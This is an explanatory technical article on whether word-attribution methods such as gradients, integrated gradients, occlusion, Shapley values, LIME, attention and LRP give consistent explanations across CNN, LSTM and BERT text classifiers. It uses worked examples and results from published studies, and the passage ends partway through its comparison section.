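# Do word-level explanation methods agree across LSTM, CNN and BERT text classifiers?

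## The classifiers, the explanation methods and three meanings of agreement

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative or news stories into world and business. Most recent classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts their parameters, often millions of numbers, until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, but a person cannot see directly from the parameters why a particular review was classified as negative. Word-level explanation methods try to explain a single prediction by giving every word of the input a score for how much it counted towards the result. The list of scores is called an attribution, and software usually displays it as a heat map in which the highest-scored words have the strongest colour.

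The same explanation method can run on many kinds of network. Experiments on text have relied heavily on convolutional networks (CNNs), recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), and BERT, a large pretrained transformer. Suppose someone trains one of each on the same film reviews, applies one method to all three, and gets three different heat maps of word importance. The networks may depend on different words, the method may work worse on one network than on another, or the difference may be no larger than chance. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what the networks compute and what the methods measure.

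### From a sentence to a label

All three networks first convert words, or pieces of words, into embeddings, which are vectors of a few hundred numbers. Words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The networks differ in how they combine these vectors.

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described a CNN with a single convolutional layer. Its basic part is the filter, a set of weights w that slides along the sentence and covers h words at a time. At each stop it computes one number,

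c = g(w · (the h word vectors, end to end) + b),

where b is a constant and g a simple non-linear function. A three-word filter makes four stops in a six-word sentence and so produces four numbers. Max-pooling then keeps the largest of the four and discards the rest. Kim used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters for each width, so a sentence of any length ends up as 300 numbers, which a final layer converts into a probability for each label. Word order matters only inside a window. A word outside the winning window has no effect on what that filter passes on, as long as its own windows stay below the maximum.

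An LSTM processes the words of a sentence in order. It keeps a state, a vector that summarises the words so far, and updates it at each word using gates, multipliers that control how much of the old state is kept and how much of the new word is added. A bidirectional LSTM makes one pass from each end and joins the two states at every position. Some classifiers send only the final output of these passes to the label layers. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses this design for its LSTM when comparing explanation methods on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. Other classifiers add attention. In the version studied in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), the network computes a weight for each position, with the weights summing to one, and passes the weighted average of the states to the label layer.

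In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built a network from layers of self-attention instead of windows or a running state. Each layer computes a new vector for every position using a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, and it recalculates the weights for each input. The smaller of their two versions has 12 layers, 12 separate sets of weights ("heads") in each layer, and 110 million parameters. They first pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence had followed another. To make a classifier, they added one output layer that takes the vector of a special marker at the front of the text, then trained all the parameters further on the labelled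 data.

BERT also splits rarer words into pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000, so a raw attribution for BERT has one score per piece. Comparing it with an attribution for an LSTM requires first combining the scores for each word's pieces. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) added up the attention on the parts of each word. A different rule for combining scores could produce a different ranking.

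### What the methods compute

Write f(x) for the model's output for the label under examination, and xᵢ for the embedding of the i-th word. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give most of the common methods in this notation, and the simplest is the gradient. The derivative of f with respect to xᵢ has one entry per embedding dimension, and its length serves as the word's score:

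gradient: ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

This measures how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in the word's vector. Multiplying by the vector itself gives a quantity closer to the word's actual contribution, and one that can be negative when the word counts against the label:

gradient times input: ∂f/∂xᵢ · xᵢ

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between gradients and contributions with a linear formula for future capital, 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher. If an investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 100, so the first ranks higher, and both rankings are correct.

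Gradients have a known weakness, which is that a function can flatten out. Once a review has enough praise in it, the output may hardly move when one more word changes, and every gradient is near zero. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, gets round this by starting from a baseline input b, a stand-in for "no word here" such as a vector of zeros, and averaging the gradient at many points on the straight line from b to x:

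integrated gradients: (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from b to x)

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They estimate that computing the scores takes between 20 and 300 gradient calls. Gradient methods are still widely used because they need little compute, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes them as a fundamental tool.

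Other methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a baseline and records the change:

occlusion: f(x) − f(x with word i replaced)

Removing one word at a time takes n + 1 runs of the model for n words. It can miss words that provide similar evidence, because removing either of two strong words may change the output little while the other is still there. Shapley values address this by testing each word alongside many different combinations of the other words. The procedure starts from the baseline, adds the words back one by one in some order, and credits each word with the change in output when it is added. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Six words have 720 orders and twenty have more than two quintillion, so Shapley sampling averages over a fixed number of random orders.

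LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates the network near one input with a model simple enough to inspect. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes the steps for text. LIME randomly chooses how many distinct words to remove and which ones, replaces every occurrence of them with an unknown-word token, and runs the classifier on the result. After many repetitions, it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words were present, giving more weight to samples close to the original sentence. The linear model's coefficients are the word scores. Because the samples are random, two runs on the same sentence and model can give different scores, which *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions as a documented drawback. Some of the difference between two models' LIME scores may therefore be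 sampling noise.

Attention weights need no extra computation in a network that has them. For an LSTM with attention, the score of word i is its weight,

attention: αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (sum of exp(eₖ) over all positions k),

where eᵢ is a number that a small learned layer computes from the state at position i. BERT has 144 sets of weights in its smaller version, and the researcher has to choose among them. Lai and colleagues took the last layer, averaged its 12 heads, and kept the weights that the marker at the front places on each word. Bastings and Filippova object to the whole practice on the ground that an attention weight belongs to a state in the middle of the network, where the vector at one position may already contain material from other words.

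Two functions from Sundararajan and colleagues show how much the definitions can differ even when the model is fully known. The first is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), evaluated at x = 2, where the function is flat. The second is min(x₁, x₂), evaluated at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The baseline is zero for both.

| Method | Flat function: x = 2 | Minimum: x₁ = 1 | Minimum: x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
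| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The gradient and gradient times input agree perfectly on the flat function, but both give zero to its only input, even though changing that input moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree on the minimum function, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

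### What "agreement" can refer to

Cross-model agreement is how closely one method's explanations of the same input match across different models. For example, the words in "The plot drags but acting shines" can be ranked by the absolute size of their scores, since a word that counts strongly against a label matters too. The order is shines, drags, acting, but, plot, the for model A and drags, shines, but, acting, the, plot for model B.

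A common measure, and the main one in Lai and colleagues, is the Jaccard similarity of the top k words, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. With k = 3, the lists share "shines" and "drags" out of four distinct words, so the Jaccard similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Kendall's tau uses the whole ranking. The six words form 15 pairs, and the two models put 12 of them in the same order and three in the opposite order ("shines"/"drags", "acting"/"but" and "plot"/"the"), so tau = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

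Those figures need to be compared with what chance would produce. Two random picks of three words out of six have an average overlap of about 0.37, and half of all such picks reach 0.5 or more, so the overlap in the example is not evidence of agreement. In a twenty-word sentence, the average for random picks of three words drops to about 0.09, and 0.5 would be a strong result. Kendall's tau averages zero for random rankings of any length, and only about one in fifteen random orderings of six words reaches 0.6. Lai and colleagues plot the overlap of random picks next to their results for this reason. They also found that longer texts mostly had lower overlap, which is probably due in part to the lower chance level.

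Longer texts also make a modest correlation easier to detect without making it stronger. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients on a bidirectional LSTM. For negative film reviews, the average tau was 0.40 on a dataset of single sentences (19 words on average) and 0.37 on one of full reviews (179 words on average). But the correlation was statistically significant for only 59% of the sentences, compared with practically all of the full reviews.

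Their comparison is a case of cross-method agreement, where the model stays fixed and the method changes. It turned out to depend heavily on the network. When Jain and Wallace swapped the LSTM for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, tau on the single sentences rose from 0.40 to 0.69. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts it went from about 0.1 to 0.65. The simpler encoder never mixes neighbouring words before the attention step, so a weight on a position is a weight on one word, which fits Bastings and Filippova's objection. (Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant while they took the gradients, so these are not quite ordinary gradients.)

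The remaining comparison is of faithfulness, which is how well a method's attributions reflect what the model used. A researcher measures the method's faithfulness on each model and checks which model has the higher score, without comparing the word lists.

These comparisons are not interchangeable. In particular, high cross-model agreement does not show that a method works. A method that scored every word by its number of letters would give identical attributions for every CNN, LSTM and BERT, but they would be unrelated to anything the models do. A method can also work correctly and still have low agreement. If one classifier predicts "positive" whenever "shines" appears and another does so whenever "but" appears, both will label the example sentence positive. A correct method will highlight a different word for each, so the top-1 overlap will be zero.

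Treating disagreement between models as a fault in the method requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the model assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. If it holds, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful to at least one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption as one that researchers rely on, but they don't defend it, and the pair of one-word classifiers shows that agreement on a single sentence is little evidence that two models reason alike. Different architectures also seldom agree on every input. On the sentence-level film reviews in Lai and colleagues, the LSTM was right 82.6% of the time and BERT 92.2%, so with only two labels they must have given different answers on at least 9.6%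 of the test sentences. Sundararajan and colleagues have a safer version of the principle, which requires identical attributions only for networks whose outputs match on every possible input. A separately trained CNN and BERT will practically never meet that condition. Atanasova and colleagues expected different architectures to have different rationales, and ran their own consistency test only between models of the same architecture.

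Agreement between methods isn't evidence of faithfulness either, because methods that share a blind spot will agree about it, as the zeros in the table show. It also doesn't establish how similar two models are. Lai and colleagues found that LIME gave different models more similar top words than the models' built-in scores did (attention, for the neural networks). When they compared methods on the same model, LIME was not consistently closer to SHAP, a family of approximations to Shapley values, than to the built-in scores, though they had predicted that it would be. They attribute the first result to LIME depending only on a model's outputs, not on how the model arrives at them. If they are right, some of the extra similarity comes from the choice of method.

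### Faithfulness, plausibility and the masking test

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They warn that a plausible explanation can be wrong, using the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model reached it. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement or on words people have marked as "correct", because a model can reach its answer through reasoning no person would use.

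Explanation methods can rank differently on plausibility and faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and compared attention, gradients and LIME on one network per dataset, an LSTM on top of either BERT or fixed word vectors. On film reviews, attention matched the human markings best, with a score of 0.417 against 0.385 for gradients and 0.280 for LIME (1 would be a perfect match). The order was reversed on a test of faithfulness, where LIME scored 0.187, gradients 0.142 and attention 0.129. Attention came last on that test in all seven datasets, but on two of them LIME was ahead on both plausibility and faithfulness.

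The faithfulness test in that experiment is a masking test. If an attribution is right about which words mattered, then hiding its top words should change the output a lot and hiding its bottom words should change it little. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write as

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of (f(x) − f(x with the first i words hidden)),

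where N is the number of words and the attribution determines the order of hiding. In the form known as comprehensiveness, the highest-scored words go first, and a high value is good. Sufficiency starts with the lowest-scored words, and a low value is good, because the words that remain should be enough to sustain the prediction.

For example, a model might give the review "surprisingly warm and funny" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and an attribution might rank its words, from most to least important, as "funny", "warm", "surprisingly" and "and". Comprehensiveness is the average drop from the original probability as the words are removed one after another in that order. If the probability falls to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the drops are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, so comprehensiveness is 0.6. Sufficiency is the same average with the words removed in the opposite order. If the probabilities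 are then 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the drops are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.3.

Papers use the same names for slightly different calculations. DeYoung and colleagues hide the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, rather than one word at a time, and average over those steps, so their numbers are not on the same scale as those from the formula above. Atanasova and colleagues mask words in steps of 10% and track the classifier's performance on the whole test set rather than its output on one sentence. These measures are all indirect. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that conclusions can change with the task and the model.

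In the four-word example, the last drop is 0.7 in both directions because every word is hidden by then and the order no longer matters. That term is the same for any attribution and depends only on the model and its output for a fully masked text. DeYoung and colleagues report the score of a random ordering next to each result because the measures depend on the underlying model. Edin and colleagues show that even the best and worst scores an attribution could reach differ between models.

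## How the same method acts inside a CNN, an LSTM and BERT

Gradient times input has the same formula for all three networks, but the meaning of the result depends on the operations between a word and the output. A CNN takes a maximum over the text, an LSTM multiplies its state by gates at every word, and BERT mixes information across positions and rescales the vectors in every layer. Some of these operations also change what occlusion and Shapley values measure, even though those methods use only the model's outputs.

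### The maximum in a CNN

Suppose a filter covers one word at a time. In one review, "good" activates it at 3, "great" at 2.8, and every other word at 0. The zero vector that stands for an absent word also gives an activation of 0. Max-pooling keeps the 3, which for simplicity is also the model's output.

A slightly stronger "good" would raise the output, but a slightly stronger "great" would not, because it would still be below 3. Gradient times input therefore gives 3 to "good" and 0 to "great". Occlusion gives 0.2 to "good", because removing it lowers the output only to 2.8, and 0 to "great". For the Shapley values, "good" adds 3 if it is added before "great" and 0.2 if it is added after, an average of 1.6. "Great" adds 2.8 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, an average of 1.4.

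If the model adds the two activations instead of taking the larger one, the output is 5.8 and the methods all agree:

| Method | Maximum: "good" | Maximum: "great" | Sum: "good" | Sum: "great" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Shapley value | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3 | 2.8 |

Both models have the same filter, and it responds to the same two words. Someone who ran gradient times input on both would still conclude that one model uses "great" and the other does not. That is correct in that deleting "great" alone changes nothing under max-pooling, but it misses that "great" would keep the output at 2.8 if "good" were missing. The methods agree perfectly for the sum and poorly for the maximum because of the pooling step, not the quality of any method. Repetition makes agreement worse, because if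 "good" appears twice, occlusion gives both copies zero, while LIME, which removes them together, would detect the effect.

A real CNN has many filters, so a word that max-pooling discards for one filter may be selected for another. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied one-layer sentiment CNNs with filters two to four words wide. They distinguish selected phrases with a high score from those selected only because nothing else in the text scored higher. For each filter, they looked for a threshold above which the class the filter favours matched the network's prediction at least 75% of the time. Setting everything below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of the pooled values on a film-review dataset and slightly increased accuracy.

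Gradient methods can still give scores to the words behind those 44%, since the final layer adds their values to the output like any others. A high score in a CNN heat map may therefore belong to a phrase that the classifier could do without. (The experiment measured accuracy over a whole dataset, so some of the discarded values may well have mattered for individual reviews.)

Gradient times input works very well inside a selected window, because a filter's activation is a sum with one term per word. In one of the networks that Jacovi and colleagues trained on product reviews, the phrase "still working perfect" scores 6.42 on a filter, with 1.58 from "still", 1.22 from "working" and 3.62 from "perfect". Gradient times input recovers exactly these terms, multiplied by the filter's weight in the final layer. Apart from any constant terms, the scores add up to the logit, the raw output before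 the network converts it to a probability. The LSTM and BERT do not have such a simple structure.

### Fading and gates in an LSTM

An LSTM updates its memory at each word according to

new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new content),

where the gates are numbers between 0 and 1. Whatever an early word puts into the memory, every later forget gate multiplies it, and the gradient back to that word contains the same product. With a forget gate of 0.9 at each step, 30 steps leave 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. At 0.99 about 0.74 would remain, and at 0.5 about a billionth.

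A small gradient for an early word may be correct. The word's content has faded by the same factor on its way forward, so the network may no longer use it. Blaming the method requires separate evidence that the network still uses the early input.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for such evidence in artificial data. Each example had 100 time steps of random noise, and only one stretch carried information about the label. They trained several recurrent networks, including a plain LSTM and a network with an attention layer on top, and compared the size of the gradients with the known location of the information. They measured the match with a weighted form of Jaccard similarity, in which 1 is a perfect match.

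| Informative steps | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | LSTM with attention: accuracy | LSTM with attention: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.048 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.048 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.045 |

The top row is not evidence against gradients, because the plain LSTM was close to guessing and had no early evidence for them to reveal. The middle row is stronger evidence. There the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used steps 30 to 70, yet its gradients had no measurable overlap with them. A weak but consistent signal over 40 steps can probably determine the label even while the output is more sensitive to small changes in the last few steps. All the overlaps are low, though. Even the modified LSTM that Ismail and colleagues propose, which lets every step draw on all earlier inputs, reached at most 0.124.

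Their experiment on brain scans is more convincing. Each recording covered a person doing a task and then resting, and the classifier had to identify the task. Networks trained only on the rest periods performed at chance, but more than 70% of the features in the top tenth by the plain LSTM's gradients came from rest. Deleting that top tenth reduced the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. Deleting the features selected using the modified network's gradients reduced it by 6%, so the plain LSTM had been relying on inputs that its own gradients ranked low.

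It is less clear how far this applies to text, because a typical sentence has about 20 words, not 100 steps, and the amount of fading depends on the gates a particular network has learned. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) points out that LSTMs were designed to prevent this kind of fading. If the forget gate stays at or near one, a word's position does not affect the credit it receives. This is compatible with the fading found in particular trained networks, because it describes what the architecture allows.

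The layers on top of the LSTM also affect the gradients. Attention gives every position a short route to the output, and in the table above the overlap for the LSTM with attention is nearly constant. A bidirectional LSTM that passes on only its two final states has no such route, and words in the middle of a text are far from both ends. Gradient results for an LSTM therefore may not be comparable between two papers, even if both use the same data.

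Gradient times input also double-counts at gates, because a gate multiplies two values. If a signal of 2 passes through a gate of 0.5, the result is 1. The derivative with respect to the signal is 0.5, so the signal's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The derivative with respect to the gate is 2, so the gate's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids this by construction. It passes the output score backwards layer by layer, splitting the amount at each unit among that unit's inputs so that the total stays the same. In an ordinary layer, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. A product of a gate and a signal needs a special rule. Arras and colleagues give everything to the signal and nothing to the gate, because a gate is meant to control the flow of information, not to be information itself. In the example, the signal gets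 1 and the gate gets 0.

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) notes that LRP and gradient times input are equivalent if LRP uses its basic rule without a stabilising constant and the network's only non-linearities are max-pooling and ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). A simple text CNN meets the condition on the network, but an LSTM does not. A researcher could therefore find that the two methods agree perfectly on the CNN and disagree on the LSTM simply because they are equivalent only on the CNN.

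The difference is large in practice. Arras and colleagues tested a five-class sentiment LSTM by removing up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, most important first. They measured the drop in accuracy on a scale where removing words at random gives 0 and removing them in the order ranked by occlusion gives 100. LRP reached 97, gradient times input 66 and the plain gradient 35. The test favours occlusion because occlusion also works by removing words, so the gap between LRP and the gradient methods is more informative than LRP's near tie with occlusion.

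Occlusion can also be unreliable on recurrent networks. The same researchers trained small LSTMs to pick two marked numbers out of a sequence and either add or subtract them. For addition, occlusion scores correlated almost perfectly with both numbers. For subtraction, where the network has to track which number came first, the correlation with the second number weakened to −0.69 (−1 would be ideal), and only 25% of the total score fell on the two marked numbers, compared with 98% for gradient times input. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, but it relies on the network behaving sensibly when a word is missing. The subtraction network probably didn't, because every training sequence contained two marked numbers and removing one produced an input unlike anything in training.

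### Mixing and rescaling in BERT

Each BERT layer has an attention step and a feed-forward network. A residual connection adds the input of each step to its output, so a word's own vector is passed on with the mixture of the other words' vectors. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Replacing a word can change the vector at every position in BERT, but in a one-layer CNN it affects only the windows that contain that word.

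The gradient-times-input scores before a normalisation step must add up to zero, whatever they add up to after it. Their sum measures how fast the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion, and normalisation cancels that growth. For example, the numbers (1, 3) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become (−1, 1). Doubling them to (2, 6) gives a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the result is again (−1, 1).

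Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give the exact relation:

total before = (1 − Var / (ε + Var)) × total after,

where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total is left. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel, so a reader cannot treat them as shares of the prediction.

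Attention has the same problem with products, because it multiplies word vectors by weights that also depend on the words. Gradient times input therefore counts each word twice, once for its content and once for its effect on the weights. Ali and colleagues show, under a simplifying assumption about the averages, that this adds a term based on the covariance between the word vectors and the numbers that determine the attention weights. The total stays the same only if that term is zero, which they consider unlikely.

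Their solution is to treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants when computing the derivatives, then apply gradient times input as usual. This resembles giving an LSTM's gates no credit, and it needs only small changes to the code. They tested it by starting with a text of only unknown-word tokens, restoring the real words in order of importance, and averaging the probability of the correct class along the way. On single-sentence film reviews, the average was 0.664 for a random order, 0.712 for last-layer attention, 0.847 for ordinary gradient times input and 0.908 for the corrected version. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting layer normalisation, since correcting attention alone gave 0.855. On longer reviews, correcting only attention lowered the score slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911. The ordinary version did much better than chance even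 though its scores don't add up correctly, so such scores can still rank words usefully.

*AttnLRP* (2024), which extends LRP to the attention layers, does give attention weights credit. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that AttnLRP divides the credit for each product equally between the attention weight and the content. It uses 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to show that the scores then depend on how the multiplication is grouped, although the function is the same. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, equal splitting gives 12 to the product in brackets and 12 to the 4, so the factors score 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they score 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out, another name for occlusion, gives each factor 24 in both cases.

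Attributions can therefore differ between two networks that compute exactly the same function, which matters when comparing architectures. You et al. built two equivalent networks for classifying images of digits, with attention layers that differed only in the order of multiplication. The *AttnLRP* scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients and occlusion each gave identical scores for both.

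On BERT, they compared both versions of LRP with occlusion. For single-sentence reviews, the version that treats attention weights as constants correlated with the occlusion scores at 0.52, and *AttnLRP* at 0.22. For full-length reviews, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But occlusion is a questionable standard here. In a masking test on the long reviews, where a higher score is better, occlusion scored 3.14, compared with 6.36 for *AttnLRP* and 6.75 for the version with constant weights. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, and removing one word at a time misses repeated evidence, as in the CNN example.

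LRP implementations also differ from one another. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers left out the redistribution through the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions ignore the position information that transformers need to represent word order. Some of the credit is then lost, and the totals no longer match the output. The simple CNN and the LSTM do not have this problem because they have no separate position vectors.

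### Settings that the name of a method leaves open

Two runs of "integrated gradients" or "the gradient" can also differ because they use different variants of the method, even when the network is the same. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME. Counting all the variants they considered, these four methods amounted to 19 procedures for an LSTM and 22 for BERT. Their measurements, described later, show that the choice of variant can determine whether a method works at all.

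The function f can be either the logit or the probability. With two classes and a probability p, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a more confident model can have probability gradients about 24 times smaller than those of another model with the same logit gradients. The ranking of words within a sentence is the same for both choices of f under gradients, gradient times input and occlusion. It can differ under integrated gradients, because p varies along the path from the baseline input.

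With more than two classes, the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others, so even occlusion can rank words differently depending on whether it uses logits or probabilities. In their word-removal experiment with five classes, Arras and colleagues also took misclassified sentences and removed the words that counted most against the true class. Choosing those words by logit-based occlusion scores raised accuracy only half as much as choosing them by probability-based scores.

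The baseline input is harder to match across models. Bastings and colleagues list a zero vector, the average word vector, and the vector of the unknown-word or mask token as options. BERT's mask token appeared constantly in pretraining, while a typical LSTM or CNN has no such token. One can also block all attention to a word's position in BERT, as You and colleagues did for their occlusion scores, but a CNN has no equivalent. The choice of baseline can even change the sign of a score. Suppose the output simply measures how positive a word is, and a mildly positive word scores 1. Its attribution is +1 against a zero baseline, but −0.5 against an unknown-word vector that scores 1.5. Both attributions correctly measure how much the word adds compared with the baseline used.

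For BERT, the rule for merging the scores of word pieces is another setting. If the model splits "unwatchable" into three pieces with scores of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, the word gets 0.3 by addition, 0.1 by averaging and 0.4 by taking the maximum. Next to "dull" with a score of 0.35, it ranks first under the maximum and second under the other two rules. Addition preserves the total, which matters for methods whose scores should sum to the output. But when scores are never negative, such as the length of a gradient, addition favours words with many pieces, so three pieces at 0.2 each outrank a whole word at 0.5. Since BERT mainly splits rare words, this can raise them in BERT's ranking but not in that of a CNN or LSTM with whole-word vectors. Occlusion avoids merging if it hides all the pieces of a word together. Hiding only one piece may change little, because BERT can often infer it from the rest.

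The plain gradient gives each word a vector with hundreds of entries, which must also be reduced to one number. The vector (0.5, −0.5) has a mean of 0, because its entries cancel, but its L2 norm (its length) is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, and its L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) is 1. For (0.1, 0.1), the mean is 0.1, the L2 norm is about 0.14 and the L1 norm is 0.2. Both norms therefore rank the first word higher. The mean ranks the second word higher, even though the output is far more sensitive to the first. Bastings and colleagues found that earlier papers had used all three reductions and called each one gradient-based explanation. Whichever reduction is used, raw scores are not comparable across models, because the embeddings may differ in scale and number of dimensions.

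Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, turn choices like these into a ten-item reporting checklist. It asks researchers to state:

- the model and the exact output they explain;
- the unit that receives a score (pieces or words, for example) and any transformation before display;
- the baseline input;
- the meaning of an absent word;
- the path or sampling scheme;
- the mathematical properties that the method guarantees;
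- the number of samples or steps, with random seeds and error estimates;
- the result of a check that the attribution changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised;
- at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
- the known weaknesses that apply.

One proposed procedure, not an established standard, for comparing two methods that disagree on one model has three steps. The first is to make sure that the output and the unit are the same, the second is to compare baselines and definitions of absence, and the third is to estimate how much of the difference is approximation error. Under this proposal, only a difference that remains after all three steps counts as a real disagreement.

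The same order of checks makes sense for one method on two models, but some settings cannot be made equal. A researcher can use logits, whole words and the same reduction for both an LSTM and BERT. But a zero-vector baseline may be close to ordinary words in one model's embedding space and far from them in the other's. A researcher can guard against this by running each model with two or more baselines. If changing the baseline alters BERT's top words as much as switching from BERT to the LSTM does, the comparison is little evidence that the models use different words.

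## Do different models highlight the same words?

Lai and colleagues compared the most important words across five text classifiers, including an LSTM and BERT, and found little overlap between those two. They did not include a CNN. Two studies from 2026 compare other kinds of models, but they use tabular data and images instead of text.

### Five classifiers and three sets of texts

Lai and colleagues used three binary classification tasks. The first used 12,000 Yelp reviews, where four or five stars counted as positive and one or two as negative. The second used SST, a standard collection of single sentences from film reviews. The third was to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid online workers, with 1,200 reviews in all. The Yelp reviews average 135 tokens, the SST sentences 20 and the hotel reviews 164. Lai and colleagues kept a fifth of each dataset for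 testing.

Two of the five models are linear support vector machines (SVMs), which learn one weight per word and add up the weights of the words in a text. They differ only in the penalty, called ℓ1 or ℓ2, that keeps the weights small. The third model is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The other two are BERT and an LSTM with attention.

| Model | Yelp | SST | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
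| SVM (ℓ2) | 92.3% | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| SVM (ℓ1) | 91.5% | 79.2% | 84.4% |
| XGBoost | 88.8% | 75.9% | 83.4% |
| LSTM with attention | 93.9% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
| BERT | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.9% |

On Yelp, the LSTM and BERT differ in accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, so a large difference between their top words is unlikely to be due to one of them being a poor classifier.

Lai and colleagues explained each model with LIME, SHAP and a score from the model itself, which they call built-in importance. This score is the size of a word's weight for the SVM, the average improvement during training from splitting on the word for XGBoost, and attention for the LSTM and BERT. They compared the top k words by absolute score, with k up to 10 for the two sets of long reviews and up to 5 for SST.

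### The overlap between the LSTM and BERT

The clearest figures are for the ten words with the highest built-in importance in each Yelp review:

| | SVM (ℓ2) | XGBoost | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (ℓ1) | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| SVM (ℓ2) | | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | | | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| LSTM | | | | 0.21 |

Two lists of ten words that share s words have a Jaccard similarity of s/(20 − s). The similarity of 0.76 between the two SVMs therefore corresponds to between eight and nine shared words, and the 0.21 between the LSTM and BERT to between three and four. The LSTM shares slightly more words with a linear SVM than with BERT, so the two neural networks do not form a separate group.

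The overlap of 0.21 is still above chance. Two random lists of ten words overlap by about 0.07 on average if the review has 80 distinct words, and by about 0.15 if it has 40. A typical Yelp review has 135 tokens, some of them repeated, so 0.21 is probably two or three times the overlap expected by chance.

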